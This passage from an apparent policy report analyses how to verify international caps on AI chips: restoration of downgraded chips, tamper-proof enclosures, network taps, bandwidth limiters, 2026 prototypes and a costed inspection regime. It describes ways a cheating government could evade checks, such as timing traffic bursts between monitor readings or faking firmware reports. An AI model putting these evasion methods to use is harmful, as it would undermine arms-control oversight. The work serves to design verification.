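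Smaller violations can also matter more with chips. The disputed items were about an eighth of the American limit of 800, and restoring them all would not have overturned the nuclear balance, since Russia had its own warheads to deter an attack. A small fraction of a chip stock can be enough for a forbidden training run, as in the earlier example of 1,600 chips out of 100,000. A government that feared such a run might be less able than Russia to live with an unresolved doubt for years.

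Chip caps are easier to test than converted weapons in one respect, because both parties to an agreement could buy the same accelerator, apply the proposed cap and have their own engineers try to defeat it before signing. Russia couldn't take an American launch tube home and try to restore it. The engineers could measure how long it takes to restore a chip's performance. Kate, for example, needed one to 48 hours per card for the CMP 170HX. Governments could then write a minimum restoration time into the agreement instead of the word "incapable". They would still have to allow for attackers better than their own engineers, and each side would have a reason to hide its best method from the other.

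The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this dispute because a capped H100 would still count against its owner's allowance. A converted Trident tube would have counted in the same way if the United States had accepted Russia's count.

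## Proposed ways to combine tests, attestation and physical controls

The draft treaty counts a capped chip as a full chip, so nobody has to rely on the cap. If an agreement gave owners credit for capping their chips, inspectors would have to verify the caps for years. There doesn't seem to be a published inspection plan for downgraded chips. Researchers have mostly designed ways to check what full-speed chips are computing, such as whether they are training a large model, but inspectors could use many of the same devices to check a cap. The main disagreement is over how far an inspector can trust electronics in the other side's building.

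### Protecting the hardware itself

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to AI accelerators. The guarantee processor, a small computer with a published design, would monitor the accelerator and check its activity against agreed rules. The enclosure would protect both the accelerator and the processor from tampering. The parties could change the rules later if enough of them approved.

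In the preferred design, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes into and out of the accelerator. It encrypts outgoing data and decides which other chips receive the key. Before a group of chips could work together, each processor could ask an outside body for permission, which might come with a bandwidth limit. The accelerator's own firmware couldn't lift this limit, and the inspector wouldn't need to understand the accelerator's internal workings.

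The best argument for this approach is that it could keep working after the owner expels the inspectors. Seals and cameras only reveal that someone has broken the rules. An enclosure that responds to tampering could destroy the chip first, for example by discharging capacitors into its circuits. Petrie and Aarne also describe firmware that would need regular authorisation from the maker or a regulator to keep the chip running. If an owner left the agreement, its chips would stop working when the authorisation expired.

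Surplus chips would need a version that can be added later. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the parts into new accelerators and waiting for these to replace older ones would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Replacing the network card would be quicker, because owners can already swap it for another maker's. But an owner could more easily separate an added part from its chip, so the plan depends heavily on the enclosure.

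Petrie and Aarne acknowledge how weak that assumption is. In early 2025 only four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think governments could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they can't estimate the cost per chip. An accelerator's enclosure must also let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat. The prototype they mention measured only power.

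It is easier to build an enclosure that shows tampering than one that prevents it. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they think it would be hard to defeat seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

### Checking from outside the chip

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that rival governments don't need a chip they both trust, and recommends that researchers give such chips much lower priority. Someone can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors, which adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The draft also notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely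 simple chips.

His system watches the cables instead:

1. A passive splitter copies the light in a fibre that leads to a group of AI servers. It consists of fused glass strands, so both sides can check it with a microscope.
2. A simple device called a network tap computes fingerprints of the traffic and sends only these to the inspector. The owner keeps the data and recomputes the fingerprints, to make sure the tap isn't leaking secrets.
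3. Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random. The owner must feed the matching data into a sealed-off room inside the data centre.
4. At least three small computer clusters in the room repeat the declared work. The owner trusts one of them, the inspector another and a third country the last. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

An owner who wants to cheat secretly has to evade every layer of this plan every time, since the inspector needs to catch only one failure. The plan also avoids the question of who holds the root of trust, because it works the same way for an Nvidia chip in Texas and a Huawei chip in Shenzhen. Cankaya wants to build it from existing parts within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the chips and ideally less than 1%.

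The system depends on guards and sensors, because an owner could bypass the taps with a hidden cable or a radio signal. Cankaya thinks such hidden channels can realistically be held below kilobits per second, but not eliminated. That may be enough, because smuggling out a 180 GB model at one kilobit per second would take about 46 years.

The taps could show that the chips' declared work accounts for the traffic, but not that an arithmetic cap is still in place. The first matters more to a treaty about training. Cankaya's optional memory check fills a machine's memory with random data, so, like the phone test described earlier, it works only if the inspector knows how much memory the machine has. On an unlocked CMP 170HX, the inspector would have filled 8 GB and missed at least 56 GB.

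### Positions between the two

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and describe six layers of checks: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think the chips' security features will probably have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

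They don't claim outside devices are ready either. They expect that owners could get around both kinds until research has advanced a good deal. Sensors also leave a margin of error, which is acceptable only if a small amount of hidden computing does little harm. This is a problem for capped chips, since 1,600 restored H100s could be enough for a forbidden run.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more willing to use the chips' own security features, provided that inspectors first physically verify the hardware. They would run attestation and network checks side by side, each with its own root of trust, so that a cheat has to defeat both. Many inspectors would be present at the start, and inspectors would return when the owner changed equipment, at random times, or when the other side demanded a visit. Harack and colleagues argue that most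 tamper-evidence measures reveal nothing about the owner's work, so an owner can agree to many of them without giving up secrets.

Scher and Thiergart rely most on physical access, as does the later treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. Of the less intrusive methods, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the links between groups of chips, which they rate as highly feasible within two years.

### Why a link cap is easier to check

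Arithmetic and memory traffic stay inside the chip package, so an inspector has to infer their limits from what the chip reports or how it behaves. Data sent to another server has to leave through a cable or other physical channel. An inspector can find the cables, remove most of them and put a limiting device on the one that remains.

A limiter on data traffic avoids the main weakness of benchmarks because the inspector, not the owner, controls it. The inspector can send it as much traffic as possible to measure how much gets through, and can read its traffic counter at any time without interrupting the owner's work. The limit holds however fast the chips become. The limiter only has to count data, so the owner can encrypt everything that passes through it.

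The method works because training needs far more communication than text generation. In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips processes different text and then exchanges its proposed changes to the model with the other groups. In text generation, a group only receives questions and returns answers. For Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 128 H100s, Scher and Thiergart calculated that training needs about 131 GB/s in each direction and text generation needs at most about 85 KB/s.

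Scher and Thiergart assume that new methods might let a cheater cut the communication needed for training by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 MB/s. To slow even that training about a hundredfold, they suggest a limit of 125 KB/s, or one megabit per second. Loading the model onto the chips at that speed would take about 75 days, so the limiter would need a fast mode for occasional large transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to make sure that the owner used this mode only for loading.

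A link cap also doesn't limit computation inside the group. By the estimate in the first section, 128 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 weeks without sending anything to another group. An eight-chip server would need nearly four years, or about 15 years if the agreement also capped the chips' arithmetic at a quarter of full speed. The arithmetic cap is therefore useful mainly as a limit on what one small group can do alone.

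### The prototypes of 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested the idea on a small scale in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They rented two servers, each with two Nvidia A100s, joined by an ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A program on each server counted the data that server sent and received. In the first comparison, training moved about 1 GB/s between the servers on average, while text generation moved about 10 kB/s, or 100,000 times less. Two later training runs with different model designs averaged 2 to 3 GB/s.

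Other kinds of generation came closer to the limit. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB/s, and short videos needed less because the chips took longer to produce each one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s, eight times Scher and Thiergart's. The image test would have exceeded the lower limit, even with only a few chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimate that a 72-chip group generating text with DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, might need 1.4 MB/s, above their own limit. A workable limit would have to depend on the number of chips and the kind of work.

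They then tried to evade the monitoring with a method called DiLoCo, in which each server trained alone for 500 steps before exchanging its results with the other. This cut the total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still showed up as bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which triggered the alert. A hard cap would also have slowed the run, because 100 GB takes about 28 hours to send at 1 MB/s.

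The trial shows a real difference in traffic on four chips, but it is weak evidence about security. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable", because the counting program runs on the owner's machine. The program took a reading every 15 seconds, so a cheat could send bursts between readings until they triggered a second alert, set at 2 GB per hour. It also didn't watch every network connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used small models and tried only one attack, basic DiLoCo. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text and might need much less communication than ordinary training.

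Amodo Design, an engineering company, dealt with part of the security problem in a separate 2026 prototype. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it limited the bandwidth of each server tray with data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. The owner's main computer therefore doesn't have to enforce the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe the prototype as a success but report no measurements, and there seems to be no published attempt to defeat it. An inspector would still have to trust the card's firmware and stop the owner from bypassing the card with another cable.

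### A worked regime for 10,000 chips

Suppose an agreement puts 10,000 surplus H100s in one guarded building, in 1,250 servers of eight chips. Signed firmware, of a kind Nvidia hasn't released, holds each chip to a quarter of its arithmetic rate. Inspectors remove the network between the servers and give each server a single connection limited to 100 KB/s in each direction. The numbers are illustrative, except those taken from earlier estimates.

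The speed cap alone would not be enough. The 10,000 capped chips together match the arithmetic rate of 2,500 full-speed H100s, so with fast links they could finish a forbidden run in about four and a half days. The link limit has to prevent this, and the other layers have to stop the owner from restoring chips and getting around the limiters. This example assumes an owner who restores 200 servers, or 1,600 chips.

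To set a baseline, inspectors record every chip's unique number, its firmware and every fuse they can read, and photograph its board. They then test the chip for an hour before the performance cap is applied and an hour afterwards. This gives each chip its own record for later comparison. The tests should take place after the chips arrive because the owner could alter them on the way. A chip that leaves the building for repair should go through the process again.

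Inspectors seal the servers and limiters, and cameras cover the doors and aisles. Cankaya also proposes keeping a continuous record of who enters and which devices they touch. To use a method like Kate's, the owner would have to open 200 of the 1,250 servers. If all 200 showed signs of opening, checking 18 random seals would give inspectors a 96% chance of finding one. If only half did, they would need to check 36 for about the same chance. Repairs are harder to handle, because if 5% of the servers need opening each year, an inspector has to watch and reseal about 62 of them.

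Once a week, the inspector's computer requests a signed firmware report from every chip and compares the chip's fuses with the baseline. This detects an ordinary firmware change or a newly burned fuse, but not tampering by an owner who has taken over the chip's security processor. Nvidia would first have to provide readable fuse data and the highest speed that the firmware allows.

Inspectors living near the site would retest six randomly chosen servers a day, or 42 a week. They would first disconnect the owner's network cables so that nobody could send a command to slow the chips. They would then copy the firmware, start the server from their own disk, and run the benchmarks at the highest settings. If 16% of the servers have had their performance restored and each test has a 50% chance of detecting a restored server, the chance of finding at least one in a week is 97%, by the sampling formula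 given earlier. The chance is zero if the owner's firmware always slows the chips when a server starts from an inspector's disk.

A power meter on each server would reveal restored chips running at full power. Limiters restrict and count traffic, and inspectors look for extra cables and radio signals.

| Layer | Evasion it stops | Evasion it leaves | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline tests | Swapped chips, or a cap that never took effect | Anything done afterwards | $44,000–70,000 of machine time |
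| Seals and cameras | Opening servers, moving chips, adding cables | Attacks by software, expertly forged seals | $500,000 |
| Firmware and fuse readings | Ordinary firmware changes, newly burned fuses | False reports from a compromised chip | Little machine time, but the maker must cooperate |
| Random retests | Restored chips that the owner has slowed by command | Modified firmware that runs slowly during tests | $39,000–61,000 of machine time a year |
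| Power meters | Long periods at full power | Restored chips kept at 250 watts, hidden power lines | $375,000 |
| Link limiters | Fast training across many servers | Training that needs very little traffic, work inside one server | $2.5 million |

Twelve inspectors, enough to keep two on duty at all times, would add $2.4 million a year at $200,000 each. At $30,000 per chip, the stock is worth $300 million, so the regime would cost a little over 1% of that to set up and about 0.8% a year to run. These figures are close to Cankaya's ideal, but they exclude the building, its guards and the maker's work on the firmware.

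If a flaw let the owner control the chips' security processor over the network, the owner could fake the firmware reports and make the chips run slowly during retests without breaking a seal. If the owner also kept the power low, the limiters would be the only remaining safeguard. A model with 90 billion parameters needs about 180 GB for each exchange, which would take three weeks at 100 KB/s. If the owner could compress it a hundredfold, as Scher and Thiergart think possible, each exchange would take five hours and the servers could manage about 34 a week. Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't know whether a dangerous training run could succeed with much less traffic than in their trial. The inspectors should therefore red-team the limiters first, and let independent teams try to train models through them before anyone sets the final limit.

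Accidental failures will also set off alarms. Testing six servers a day means 17,520 chip tests a year, so if one test in 1,000 fails by accident, inspectors will face about 18 false alarms a year. Cankaya warns that a cheat can pass off violations as accidental faults if inspectors excuse them, while treating each fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. One solution is to isolate the suspect server at once, repeat the test with both sides present, and send the chip to a joint laboratory if it fails again.

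Even if every layer works, the regime can warn of a breakout but can't prevent one. Scher and Thiergart note that link limits are easy to reverse, which makes it easier for a government to accept them and also to leave. If reconnecting a server took 15 minutes, 20 technicians could reconnect all 1,250 in about 16 hours. Storing the removed switches and cables in another country would extend this to the time needed to buy and deliver new ones. Petrie and Aarne's enclosures could add more time if they survived an attack by a government.

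### If the chips stay with their owner

Suppose the same 10,000 chips stay in the owner's data centres, spread over 25 sites with 50 servers each. Keeping 12 inspectors at every site would cost $60 million a year, a fifth of what the chips are worth, so the inspectors would have to travel between sites.

Sampling is much weaker when inspectors have to travel between sites. A careful owner would put all 200 restored servers in four of the 25 sites rather than spread them evenly, because inspectors might then find one on almost any visit. Inspectors who visited three random sites a week would have a 42% chance of reaching one of the four in that week. They would need to visit 13 for a 96% chance, and the test would still have to expose the chips. The time inspectors need to pass through security would also give the owner notice.

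The secured area would have to be a locked cage or sealed racks rather than the whole building, because the owner's staff and uncapped chips would be nearby. Each cage would need its own cameras, limiters and meters, and inspectors would have to check that no cable ran to the rest of the data centre. Baker and colleagues note that security cameras are already standard in data centres, but the agreement would need cameras that show tampering and recordings that inspectors can check on site. Harack and colleagues also propose monitoring the doors and other points equipment must pass through.

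Between visits, inspectors would depend more on reports sent over the internet, the part of attestation that the 2025 attacks damaged most. They would also depend more on staff. Restoring 200 servers at four sites and hiding the work would probably involve technicians, network engineers and managers, any of whom could report it. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, but can't say how well the programmes would work against a small, carefully chosen team.

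The owner's data centres could still be acceptable for small numbers of chips, or for chips with a cap that takes months to remove. Moving chips capped only by firmware to one guarded site would probably cost less than making 25 ordinary data centres equally hard to cheat in.
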